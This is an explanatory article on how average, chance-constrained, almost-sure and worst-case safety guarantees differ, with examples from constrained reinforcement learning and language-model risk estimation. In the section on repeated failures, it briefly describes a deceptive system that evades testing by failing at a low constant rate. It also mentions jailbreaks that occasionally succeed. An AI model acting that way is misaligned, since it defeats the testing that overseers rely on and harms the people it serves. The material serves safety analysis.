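# Average-case and almost-sure guarantees in AI safety claims

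## What separates a guarantee on average from a guarantee for every case?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by proof or measurement, that the harm it does or the rate at which it does something forbidden stays within a limit. Some guarantees hold on average, for example that the mean harm per conversation stays below a limit, or that a robot hits something on fewer than one trip in a hundred. Others hold for every conversation or trip, or "almost surely", which means for all of them except a set with probability zero. Researchers seek both kinds for systems that learn by trial and reward, for language models, and for the filters that screen a model's outputs. Average guarantees are usually easier to get, but they are also easy to misread, because a sentence like "the model keeps harm below the limit" could describe either kind.

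Suppose chatbot A causes 1 unit of harm in one conversation per thousand, chatbot B causes 1,000 units in one conversation per million, and neither causes harm in its other conversations. If a unit is, for example, one person ill for a day after following bad advice, B's rare failure makes a thousand people ill at once.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a long-run share. System A, for example, has a probability of 0.001 of causing harm in a given conversation, or about 1 in 1,000 conversations over the long run. An expected value, or expectation, is a long-run average, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. System A's harm is 1 unit when it occurs, so its expected harm per conversation is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 units. System B causes 1,000 units of harm with a probability of 0.000001, so its expected harm is also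 0.001 units.

The two systems still behave very differently. In a million conversations, System A will produce about a thousand small incidents, almost always between 900 and 1,100. System B has a 37% chance of producing none, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. No conversation with either chatbot causes the average harm of 0.001 units. A tester who holds 10,000 conversations with each will see about ten incidents from A and has a 99% chance of seeing none from B.

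### How strong the bound is

A violation is any event that the claim rules out. A run can be a conversation, a robot's trip or a single answer, and its cost, C, is a number that measures how unsafe it is. E stands for expected value and P for probability. A limit d on the cost can take four forms.

- An expected-value guarantee limits the average: E[C] ≤ d.
- A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run: P(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. Often the bad event is simply that the run contains a violation.
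- An almost-sure guarantee puts the probability of a good run at one: P(C ≤ d) = 1.
- A worst-case guarantee has no probabilities in it: C ≤ d for every input or run in a stated set.

These forms of guarantee rank the two chatbots differently. Their expected harm is equal. B does better under a chance constraint against any harm at all, because it is a thousand times less likely than A to cause any. A does better if the constraint concerns only conversations that cause more than 10 units of harm, because A never causes that much and B does so once in a million conversations. An almost-sure cap of 1 unit per conversation holds for A but not for B, and a cap of zero fails for both. A developer free to choose the form of guarantee could truthfully present either chatbot as the safer one.

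Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing a safety constraint for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and work out how they relate. They note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward. They group the chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, with the formulations that use expectations. This makes sense because a probability is itself an average. If each run scores 1 when it contains a violation and 0 when it does not, the average score is the probability of a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They write one constraint on an average, which limits either accumulated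 cost or collision probability depending on what they put inside it. It is therefore important to know what has been averaged, because a limit on the average of yes-or-no scores covers only how often things go wrong, while a limit on average harm also reflects how badly.

"Almost surely" is closer to "in every case" than "on average" is, but the two still differ. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely, is almost surely not exactly 0.5, because a single point has no width and so has probability zero. Yet 0.5 is still a possible outcome. When there are only finitely many outcomes and each has positive probability, the two guarantees are the same, because an event with probability one must include every outcome.

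Language models are close to this second situation. A model picks each fragment of text at random, and in the usual design every possible fragment has a probability above zero. Every text up to the length limit then has some chance of appearing, so an almost-sure guarantee against forbidden texts fails unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely fragments or something outside the model blocks the output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many answers to the same query and found that many queries have a small but nonzero chance of producing a harmful answer. These queries include jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that the model turns down nearly every time.

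Worst-case guarantees also have conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with mathematical assurances, includes the possibility of a formal proof that a system obeys its safety specification for all inputs, relative to a model of how the world behaves. It also allows probabilistic bounds and asymptotic guarantees, which hold only in a limit. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "guaranteed" in a title which kind of guarantee is meant.

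### What the average runs over

Suppose a chatbot fails on an average of 1 question in 1,000. It might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any question badly, because its sampling is random, or it might answer one particular question in a thousand badly every time and the rest perfectly. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, the failure rate is 100% for a person who needs the answer to that particular question.

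A marginal guarantee limits the overall rate, so it holds on average over all inputs but may fail for particular inputs or groups. A per-instance guarantee holds for every input, though it may only limit a probability. For example, "each question has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer" is a per-instance guarantee, but bad answers are still possible.

Failures that are rare on average can also be concentrated among certain users or in one period of time. A failure rate of 0.1% over all users could mean a rate of 10% for the 1% who write in a less common language and no failures for everyone else. Over a year, the same average could mean that nothing works for nearly nine hours straight.

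Jones and colleagues separate two sources of chance: randomness in the model's answers and variation in the queries it receives. For a fixed query, such as one asking how to make chlorine gas, they define the elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then treat queries as draws from a distribution and study how elicitation probabilities vary across it. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a single average over queries and answers would hide.

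The choice of input distribution can affect an average-case guarantee more than the system does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the probability of catastrophic behaviour, meaning behaviour that must never occur, over a chosen distribution of inputs. It suggests treating a red team (people or programs that try to make a system misbehave) as a process that generates inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce an input that triggers catastrophic behaviour. Two red teams give two distributions, and so two different probabilities for the same model, and neither distribution necessarily matches what the public will type.

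### The confidence behind the bound

Many guarantees also come with a confidence level, which is separate from how often the system fails. It is how often the procedure used to produce the bound yields a true one. A procedure that learns from random data, or estimates from random samples, will sometimes produce a false bound because the data happen to be unrepresentative.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee on average. Its agent learns to act in surroundings whose dynamics it does not know. The agent draws many candidate models of those dynamics and accepts only policies (rules for choosing actions) that keep expected cost low under all of them. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent uses during learning has an expected cost of at most d. If δ = 0.025 and d = 5, there is at least a 95%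 probability that every such policy has an average cost of at most 5. This does not mean that 95% of runs cost at most 5, and the paper states explicitly that individual runs may exceed the limit. The 95% refers to repetitions of the whole learning process, while the average of 5 refers to repeated runs under one policy.

Confidence and failure rate are harder to keep apart when the guarantee is itself about a probability. Mestres and colleagues bound how far a policy can stray from its constraint over many rounds of training, and their confidence in the bound falls with each round. If every update carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad estimate, the confidence after 1,000 updates is still at least 90%. With a chance constraint, the full claim might be that, with 90% confidence, the probability of a collision on each trip is at most 5% plus a margin for estimation error. The 90% is the confidence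 that this limit holds, not the probability of a collision or of avoiding one. The same distinction arises whenever testers infer a rate from a finite number of trials.

### What follows from an average

Averages do carry some information about single runs, and a few short arguments show how much.

Start with a cost that cannot be negative and has average μ. Pick a threshold a. Every run that costs at least a contributes at least a to the average, so the share of such runs multiplied by a cannot exceed μ. Dividing by a gives Markov's inequality:

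P(C ≥ a) ≤ μ / a

For System B, μ is 0.001 and the threshold of interest is 1,000 units. The inequality therefore limits the probability of at least that much harm to 0.001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is exactly how often B fails. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because B has that average and reaches the bound. The bound is the same for System A, although A never causes 1,000 units of harm in a conversation, because someone who knows only the average has to allow for the possibility that the system is B.

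A guarantee that harm averages no more than 0.001 units per conversation still allows rare, severe harm. A system can meet it while causing a million units of harm in one conversation per billion, or a billion units in one per trillion. The guarantee limits only the product of size and frequency, so the harm can be of any size if it is rare enough. This is hard to accept when the harm can't be undone.

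A different argument applies to the number of violations, because any run with a violation has a count of at least one. The probability of any violation therefore cannot exceed the expected count. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a robot takes 1,000 steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the expected count is 0.1 and the chance of any collision is at most 10%. If the chance per step is 1 in 1,000, the expected count is 1 and the bound is 100%, which gives no information. An expected count of 1 is consistent with a robot that collides exactly once on every trip, and also with a robot that collides 100 times on one trip in a hundred and never on the others.

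Mestres and colleagues turn the union bound into a design rule. To keep the probability of entering a forbidden region below 5% over 500 steps, a designer can divide the 5% equally among the steps and train the robot so that its average chance of being in the region is at most 1 in 10,000 per step. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the 5% chance constraint, but a policy can meet the constraint and still exceed the limit. For example, a robot that enters the region on 1% of its trips and stays there for 100 steps each time satisfies the constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, twenty times the 0.05 that the limit allows over 500 steps. Designers who use the average as a stand-in for the probability may therefore reject acceptable policies.

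The rule also requires violations to count equally whenever they occur. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, giving each step slightly less weight than the one before, so late violations barely count. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowance of 5%, the guarantee for a run of 101 steps is about 8.6% instead of 5%. For 1,001 steps, the formula gives a number far above 1, which means there is no guarantee.

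If a cost cannot be negative, zero is the only average that settles individual cases. When the average is exactly zero, the cost is zero almost surely. This follows from Markov's inequality, since with μ = 0 the probability of a cost of at least a is zero for every positive a. Any positive cost with nonzero probability would raise the average above zero, and no negative cost could offset it. An average of one in a billion still allows enormous costs at tiny probabilities. No finite series of tests can distinguish that average from zero.

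An average cost of zero implies zero cost with probability one only if costs cannot be negative, a condition that is easy to overlook. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 and flag that assumption as important for their proofs. The assumption fails if safe behaviour earns credit. For example, a system that scores −1 on 999 runs and +999 on the thousandth has an average of exactly zero. In the construction by Mestres and colleagues, each safe step scores slightly below zero and each unsafe step slightly below one, and the constraint is "expected cost at most zero". Someone who applied the zero-average fact there would wrongly conclude that the robot never enters the forbidden region, because the 5% allowance is built into the negative scores.

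### What repetition does to a small failure rate

A developer who reports a failure rate per run is describing one run, and deployed systems run many times. If each run fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of some tells one nothing about the others, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

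1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 1,000 runs, 9.5% over 10,000, and 63% over 100,000. Over a million runs, a failure is almost certain. Reducing the chance over 100,000 runs to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million per run. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, while test sets hold hundreds or thousands. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 10,000 failures daily.

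The Alignment Research Center applies the same arithmetic to a system that behaves well in training but has bad intentions. Such a system doesn't need to recognise when it is being tested. It could act catastrophically at a constant rate, low enough that it never does so during training but high enough that it probably will over a much longer deployment.

Real queries do not all have the same failure probability p, so Jones and colleagues multiply the separate success probabilities, which makes the aggregate risk 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a fixed list of queries, this risk is higher when the rates are uneven than when every query fails at the average rate. Suppose 99,999 queries never fail and one always does. The average failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but a deployment that includes all of them is certain to fail. If every query had that average rate, the probability of at least one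 failure would be 63%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to break. The statistics notes *Independence of Events* (no date) list multiplying probabilities without first establishing independence as a common mistake. For AI systems, this mistake can make the estimated chance of any failure too high or too low. Suppose a software update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes every run fail, and that no run fails otherwise. Each run still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, but the chance of any failure in 100,000 runs is also 1 in 100,000, instead of the 63% it would be if the runs were independent. If the flaw is present, all 100,000 runs fail. Now suppose instead that exactly one run in each batch of 100,000 meets an input that makes it fail, and that nobody knows which run it will be. Each run has the same chance of failing as before, but every batch is certain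 to contain a failure. In all three cases, the expected number of failures per 100,000 runs is one.

The union bound still holds when runs are dependent, because it doesn't assume independence. The formula with (1 − p)^n does, so it can fail. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect to dependence between runs. If there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero, the average rate is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of any failure in 100,000 runs is just under 10%, and the likely number of failures, if there are any, is about ten. For the same average rate, this clustering makes it more likely that no failures occur, but it also means many more failures when any do. Clustering is a better default assumption for deployed models than independence, because copies of one model share all their weights and a jailbreak that works for one user soon spreads to others.

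Wrongly assuming independence can also make an event inside a single run look impossible. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action only when 20 internal features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the probabilities gives 10^−40, which is effectively zero. But if the features share a cause and always activate together, the true probability is 1%. In a smaller example from the group, a network computes a scrambled yes-or-no value from its input, computes it again and checks whether the two values agree. They always do, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin flips puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

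### "Almost surely" under which model?

These calculations take the probabilities as given. Probabilities come from a model, which lists what can happen and how likely each outcome is, and an event is almost sure only relative to that model. Suppose engineers model the error of a distance sensor as never more than 5 centimetres and prove that a robot which stops 10 centimetres short of the wall almost surely never touches it. If ice then forms on the sensor and the reading is off by a metre, the robot hits the wall, even though the proof is still correct under the model's assumptions.

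Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula while examining fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. The argument delivers the probability of X given A, written P(X | A). What people want to know is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening given such a flaw, then the possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. That is a thousand times the report's figure. They add that a claim of impossibility means only that the catastrophe has zero probability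 if the argument is sound, or P(X | A) = 0.

Replacing the one-in-a-billion bound in that example with an almost-sure guarantee sets P(X | A) to zero and lowers the total from 1.001 in a million to 1 in a million. The improvement is a tenth of one percent, because nearly all the risk lay in the chance that the argument was unsound. Past a certain point, checking the model would do more good than tightening the bound.

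Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones. They regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. Biomedical papers are only a rough guide to proofs about AI. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate or its calculation is mistaken. Software that checks proofs line by line removes most calculation mistakes, but it doesn't fix an inadequate model, such as a sensor model that leaves out ice.

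Extra uncertainty can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is close to zero, nearly any correction raises it because there is almost no room below. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the formula leads nowhere because doubt about arguments never ends. They say a second, independent argument reduces the doubt even if it cannot remove it. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, both are flawed only one time in a million.

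The example may understate the risk from AI systems, because its figures make a catastrophe unlikely even when the argument is flawed. That is reasonable if nothing pushes events towards the flaw, but a system that plans by searching for the best predicted outcome does push them that way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The search then tends to select actions whose danger the model underestimates, so P(X | not A) may be much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. At one in ten, the example's total becomes one in ten thousand.

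Every method needs a model. Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their assumptions include a particular form of random noise, a known limit on how far the real dynamics differ from a starting model, and at least one policy that is safe throughout that range. They contrast their approach with a common technique that samples scenarios from a distribution and bounds the probability of a violation under that distribution, which does not by itself certify safety under the actual dynamics. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives bounds that do not require anyone to know the true model of the world, but assume that it is among the theories the system considers. Worst-case guarantees also depend on a model, through the stated set of inputs and, for a system that acts in the world,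 through the description of how the world responds.

Even when the stated model is right, the guarantees differ a good deal in what they imply about one particular run.

| Guarantee | What it implies about one run | What it leaves possible in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value: average cost at most μ | If costs cannot be negative, a cost of a or more has probability at most μ/a | A cost of any size, if it is rare enough |
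| Chance constraint: violation probability at most δ | A violation has probability at most δ | A violation, with no limit on its severity |
| Almost sure | No violation, with probability one | Only outcomes with probability zero |
| Worst case over a stated set | No violation, if the run lies in the set | Anything, if the run lies outside the set |
| Marginal: average failure rate at most δ | A run picked at random from the whole population fails with probability at most δ | Certain failure for this particular input or user |
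| Per instance: failure rate at most δ for each input | This input leads to failure with probability at most δ | The failure itself, unless δ is zero |

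## What does constrained reinforcement learning promise?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while a separate measure of harm stays within a limit. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action. It receives a reward r and a cost c, and the surroundings move to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that

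maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, the sums run over one episode (a complete run of the task), and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight.

The constraint guarantees an expected value, averaged over starting states, the agent's random choices and chance events in the environment. In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because it resembles the reward. Both are expected sums, so the same methods can estimate and optimise them.

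With a constraint, the designer can state the acceptable amount of harm directly. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, they would have to guess which multiple leads to that amount.

### How training enforces the average

Lagrangian methods search for the right multiple during training. They put a price λ on each unit of cost, and the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d. The training program then adjusts the price. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the usual update:

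λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d))

With a small step size, η = 0.01, and a limit of 25, a batch of episodes with an average cost of 40 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.15, and a batch with an average of 20 lowers it by 0.05. If the average stays above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty for risky behaviour outweighs the reward it brings. Only the average enters the update, so four episodes with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100 have the same effect on the multiplier as four episodes with a cost of 25 each.

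Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, limits cost directly instead of subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. It builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. CPO adds the cost constraint to that update, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues explain in *Sauté RL* (2022). At each update, CPO searches for more reward among nearby policies whose estimated average cost stays within the limit. Because the estimate comes from a finite batch of episodes, it can be too low, and the updated policy can then break the constraint.

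### What counts as safe in a benchmark

Many results in this field come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals while avoiding hazards, and from a later collection, Safety-Gymnasium. A common limit is 25 units of cost per episode, which Keswani and colleagues apply to all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their main comparison. Other papers use 20 for Safety Gym, including *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, each unsafe step adds 1 unit of cost, so the limit allows twenty unsafe steps per episode.

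These limits serve to compare algorithms, and nobody derived them from how much harm people would accept. Sootla and colleagues, for example, set theirs to the average cost of an agent they had trained without constraints.

In the results table of Keswani and colleagues, an algorithm counts as safe on a task if its average cost is at most 25. Their own algorithm passes on a hopping-robot task with a cost of 12.53 ± 23.38. They describe the second number as a standard error across five training runs. If all the values behind the average lay between 0 and 25, their standard deviation could not exceed about 14 and their standard error would be smaller still, so some of the results must have been above the limit. On a swimming task, a competing algorithm with a cost of 25.54 ± 0.65 counts as a violation because its average is about half a unit over the limit, although its results were far more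 consistent.

Keswani and colleagues also tested driving in a simulator with random traffic. Each collision or departure from the road counted as 1 unit of cost, and the limit was 0.1 per episode. Every algorithm settled above the limit, which the researchers attributed to the unavoidable randomness of the traffic.

### Seven constraints and how they convert

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven constraints that researchers put in place of the standard one or alongside it.

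| Constraint | What has to hold | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total cost of a run is at most d | Becomes a limit on expected cost at each step |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The average number of unsafe steps is at most d | Becomes a limit on expected total cost |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state is at most δ | No exact conversion, but a limit on expected visits is a stricter substitute |
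| Expected cost at each step | The average cost at step t is at most dₜ | General form for costs limited on average |
| Almost-sure total cost | With probability one, a run's total cost is at most d | Becomes an almost-sure limit on each step |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | With probability one, every step costs at most d | Special case of a changing limit |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | With probability one, step t costs at most dₜ | General form for almost-sure limits |

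Some of the conversions are simple. A count of unsafe steps is a total cost in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. A fixed limit is a special case of a limit that can change, such as the one a robot car needs on a road with several speed limits.

Wachi and colleagues turn a limit on total cost into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget. If the limit is 25 and the run has already cost 22, the next step may cost at most 3. Because costs cannot be negative, the run's final total is within 25 if and only if every step obeys this rule.

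The converted limits are harder to use than they look in the table. In the almost-sure case, the limit on the next step depends on what has already happened in the run, so the agent has to keep track of it. In the expected-value case, the limit depends on the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so a designer cannot write the limits down before knowing which policy the agent will follow.

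None of the conversions turns a constraint on average cost into an almost-sure one. An almost-sure constraint does imply the average one, because a policy whose cost never exceeds d has an average cost of at most d.

The survey also records which algorithms have a theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after convergence, when the policy has settled. It lists neither kind for CPO, nor for TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which add a penalty on cost to two popular training algorithms. It also lists none for several other methods in widely used software libraries, such as RCPO, PCPO and PID-Lagrangian. These algorithms may still behave well, but the main evidence for that is experimental. Mestres and colleagues likewise write that methods of this type generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Some algorithms for the same problem do have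 guarantees, including CRPO after convergence and DOPE at both stages, but these too cover only the average cost.

### Limiting the worst share of runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs, lies between an average and an almost-sure limit. If 95 of 100 runs cost 10 and the other five cost 100, the overall average is 14.5 but the CVaR for the worst 5% is 100. With ε = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest cost that has any real chance of occurring.

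A CVaR limit of d means that fewer than a share ε of runs have a cost above d, because otherwise the worst share ε of runs would all be above d, and so would their average. It also bounds extreme costs more tightly than the same limit on the average over all runs. If costs cannot be negative and average at most 25, up to 2.5% of runs can have a cost of 1,000 or more. If the worst 5% of runs average at most 25, the figure falls to 0.125%, a twentieth of that. A sufficiently rare run can still have an arbitrarily high cost.

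To train with such a limit, Keswani and colleagues update the multiplier λ using the worst share of recent episodes instead of the average over all of them. In their tests, smaller values of ε gave lower costs with similar rewards, while ε = 1 often left the cost near or above the limit. However, their results table compares the algorithms by average cost, so it does not show directly whether the worst episodes met the limit.

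Shrinking ε does not steadily approach an almost-sure guarantee, because there is too little data on the rarest runs. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a model of the cost distribution has a typical error of size e, its CVaR estimate for the worst fraction ε of runs is off by at most e/√ε. An error of 1 unit could shift the estimate by up to 2 units for the worst quarter of runs, 10 for the worst 1%, and 1,000 for the worst one in a million.

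### An average of five and a maximum of five

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of limit on a task small enough to solve by hand. The agent can go left or right. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose the limit on expected damage is d. An agent that goes left with probability p each time goes left p/(1 − p) times on average before it goes right. Setting this average equal to d gives p = d/(1 + d), the best choice for an agent that does not remember its past. For d = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6 each time.

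The policy satisfies its constraint exactly, but the damage varies widely between episodes. The probability of at least k units of damage is (5/6)ᵏ, so about a third of episodes cause more than 5 units and about 2.6% cause at least 20. One episode in six causes none, because the agent goes right immediately.

With an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. Every episode causes 5 units of damage and earns 5 units of reward. The average reward is the same as before, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce it in this task. The policy also meets the limit on expected damage, which allows both 5 units every time and a spread from 0 to well over 20.

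In a second version of the task, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. An agent that stops when it has used up its budget earns about 8.3 units on average and always earns at least 5. Under the expected-damage limit, the memoryless agent has the same average but earns nothing in roughly one episode in nine.

The almost-sure policy needs memory because an agent that sees only its current position cannot tell its first turn from its sixth. If it has any chance of going left, it will sometimes go left six times in a row, so the only memoryless policy that stays within the limit is to go right immediately and earn nothing. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs to track only one extra number, the remaining damage budget.

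They also show how to check whether an action is still safe. For each state and action, they calculate the smallest budget that guarantees the agent can stay within its limit. To do this, they take the worst next state that could follow, add the damage that might occur on the way, and assume that the agent then acts as cautiously as it can. The calculation requires only a list of the possible transitions, so nobody has to measure how likely each one is.

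Learning that list from data can still take a long time. Their bound requires a number of samples proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 100 states, four actions and μ = 0.01, about 1,430 samples of each state-action pair give 95% confidence that the list is complete. If μ is one in a million, the number rises to about 14 million. A dangerous transition that never appears in the samples counts as impossible in the learned model, so a policy can be almost surely safe in that model but unsafe in reality. The resulting guarantee therefore holds only with a certain confidence, even though the constraint itself is almost sure.

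### Sauté RL and the price of running out

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") applies the idea of a remaining budget to larger problems, where listing every state is impractical. Sootla and colleagues modify the task without changing the learning algorithm.

1. The episode starts with a safety budget z equal to the limit d.
2. After each step, the program subtracts the cost of that step from z. If the constraint discounts later costs, it also divides the result by the discount factor.
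3. The agent sees z as part of the state, so it can act more carefully as the budget runs down.
4. If z falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty instead of its normal score.

The infinite penalty turns a problem about averages into an almost-sure one. A policy with a positive chance of exceeding its budget has an infinite expected penalty, so any policy with a finite expected score must stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy also solves the original almost-sure problem, provided that a policy with a finite score exists.

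Computers cannot train with infinite penalties, so in practice the penalty is a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. However, they acknowledge that in some settings the policy for a large n may not approximate the almost-sure policy well.

For example, suppose n is 200 and the agent loses n units of reward each time it exceeds its budget. A shortcut adds 10 units of reward to every episode and breaks the budget in one episode out of a hundred. The expected penalty is 2 units per episode, so the agent gains by taking the shortcut, as it would for any n below 1,000. With any finite penalty, the agent will accept a shortcut that breaks the budget rarely enough and adds enough reward.

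Making n very large causes other problems. In a test with a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical difficulties.

Sootla and colleagues trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points and tested most of the policies on 100 runs each. In a task where a single pendulum had to swing upright without lingering in a forbidden range of angles, no Sauté run exceeded the budget, but some runs of CPO and the Lagrangian methods did. They describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but a policy that fails once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

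On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost within the limit, but they learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The starting position therefore largely determined whether a run would exceed the limit. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the Sauté agent, it became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

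In Safety Gym, where the state has dozens of dimensions, a few Sauté RL runs exceeded the cost limit of 20, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it regularly. A method that limited the average cost of the worst 1% of runs performed almost as well as Sauté RL in Safety Gym, but it failed on a task with a robot arm, and a significant number of its runs still exceeded the limit.

Sauté RL offers no protection while the agent is learning. The agent finds out which actions exhaust the budget by taking them, which is harmless in a simulator but could cause damage with a real robot.

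### Blocking actions before they happen

A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that blocks any action it cannot verify as safe. The agent can then learn by trial and error from the start, because the shield forbids or replaces dangerous actions.

Control barrier functions give engineers one way to build such a component. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and then allows only actions for which

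h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. For a robot that must stay 10 centimetres from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall minus 10 centimetres. With α = 0.2, a robot whose h is 100 centimetres can use up at most 20 of them in the next step, then at most 16 of the remaining 80, and so on. It can come as close to the boundary as it likes, but it never crosses it.

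This works only if the engineer can predict the next state, or at least bound the prediction error, and if every safe state has an allowed action. For a fast vehicle, for example, h has to include the stopping distance as well as the distance to an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If h ignores speed, the car can reach a state in which no available action satisfies the rule.

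Algorithms that guarantee safety during learning often assume considerable knowledge of the environment. Wachi and colleagues (2023) give the example of methods that require known, deterministic transitions and a safety cost that varies regularly between similar states. Their algorithm, MASE, does not require known transitions. It learns to predict each action's safety cost with a margin of error, and allows the action only if the prediction plus the margin is within the current limit. With a limit of 0.5, MASE would allow an action with a predicted cost of 0.3 ± 0.1 but reject one with a predicted cost of 0.45 ± 0.1, because the latter's cost could reach 0.55.

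If no action passes, MASE makes an emergency stop and returns the agent to its starting state. It also penalizes the agent for the action that led to the stop, so the agent learns to avoid such situations. With an ordinary shield, the agent might never learn to propose better actions, and the shield can keep overriding it.

MASE addresses a problem with an almost-sure constraint, but its theorem guarantees safety only with probability at least 1 − δ, because the margins of error might be too narrow. The proof also assumes that the emergency stop works from every state. That is reasonable for a robot arm in a factory, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that human rescue may be too expensive in hazardous places.

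In two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it repeatedly, even after training had settled, and Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes. MASE finished with less reward than the others. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to wide error margins, which trigger unnecessary emergency stops and so reduce the agent's exploration.

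### When stricter limits cost too much

How much reward an agent loses under a strict limit depends on the task. In the left-or-right example, it loses none. In the Safety Gym tests of Sauté RL, most runs earned as much as those of TRPO-Lagrangian, but a few in which the agent put safety far ahead of the task lowered the average. MASE lost more reward, partly because of uncertainty about which actions were safe. Better predictions could recover that part of the loss without loosening the limit.

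Strict limits can also make learning easier. Castellano and colleagues argue that once an agent has identified the unsafe states and actions, it can leave them out of its search for a good policy, so it needs less data and computation. This advantage is greatest when a few observations are enough to recognise danger.

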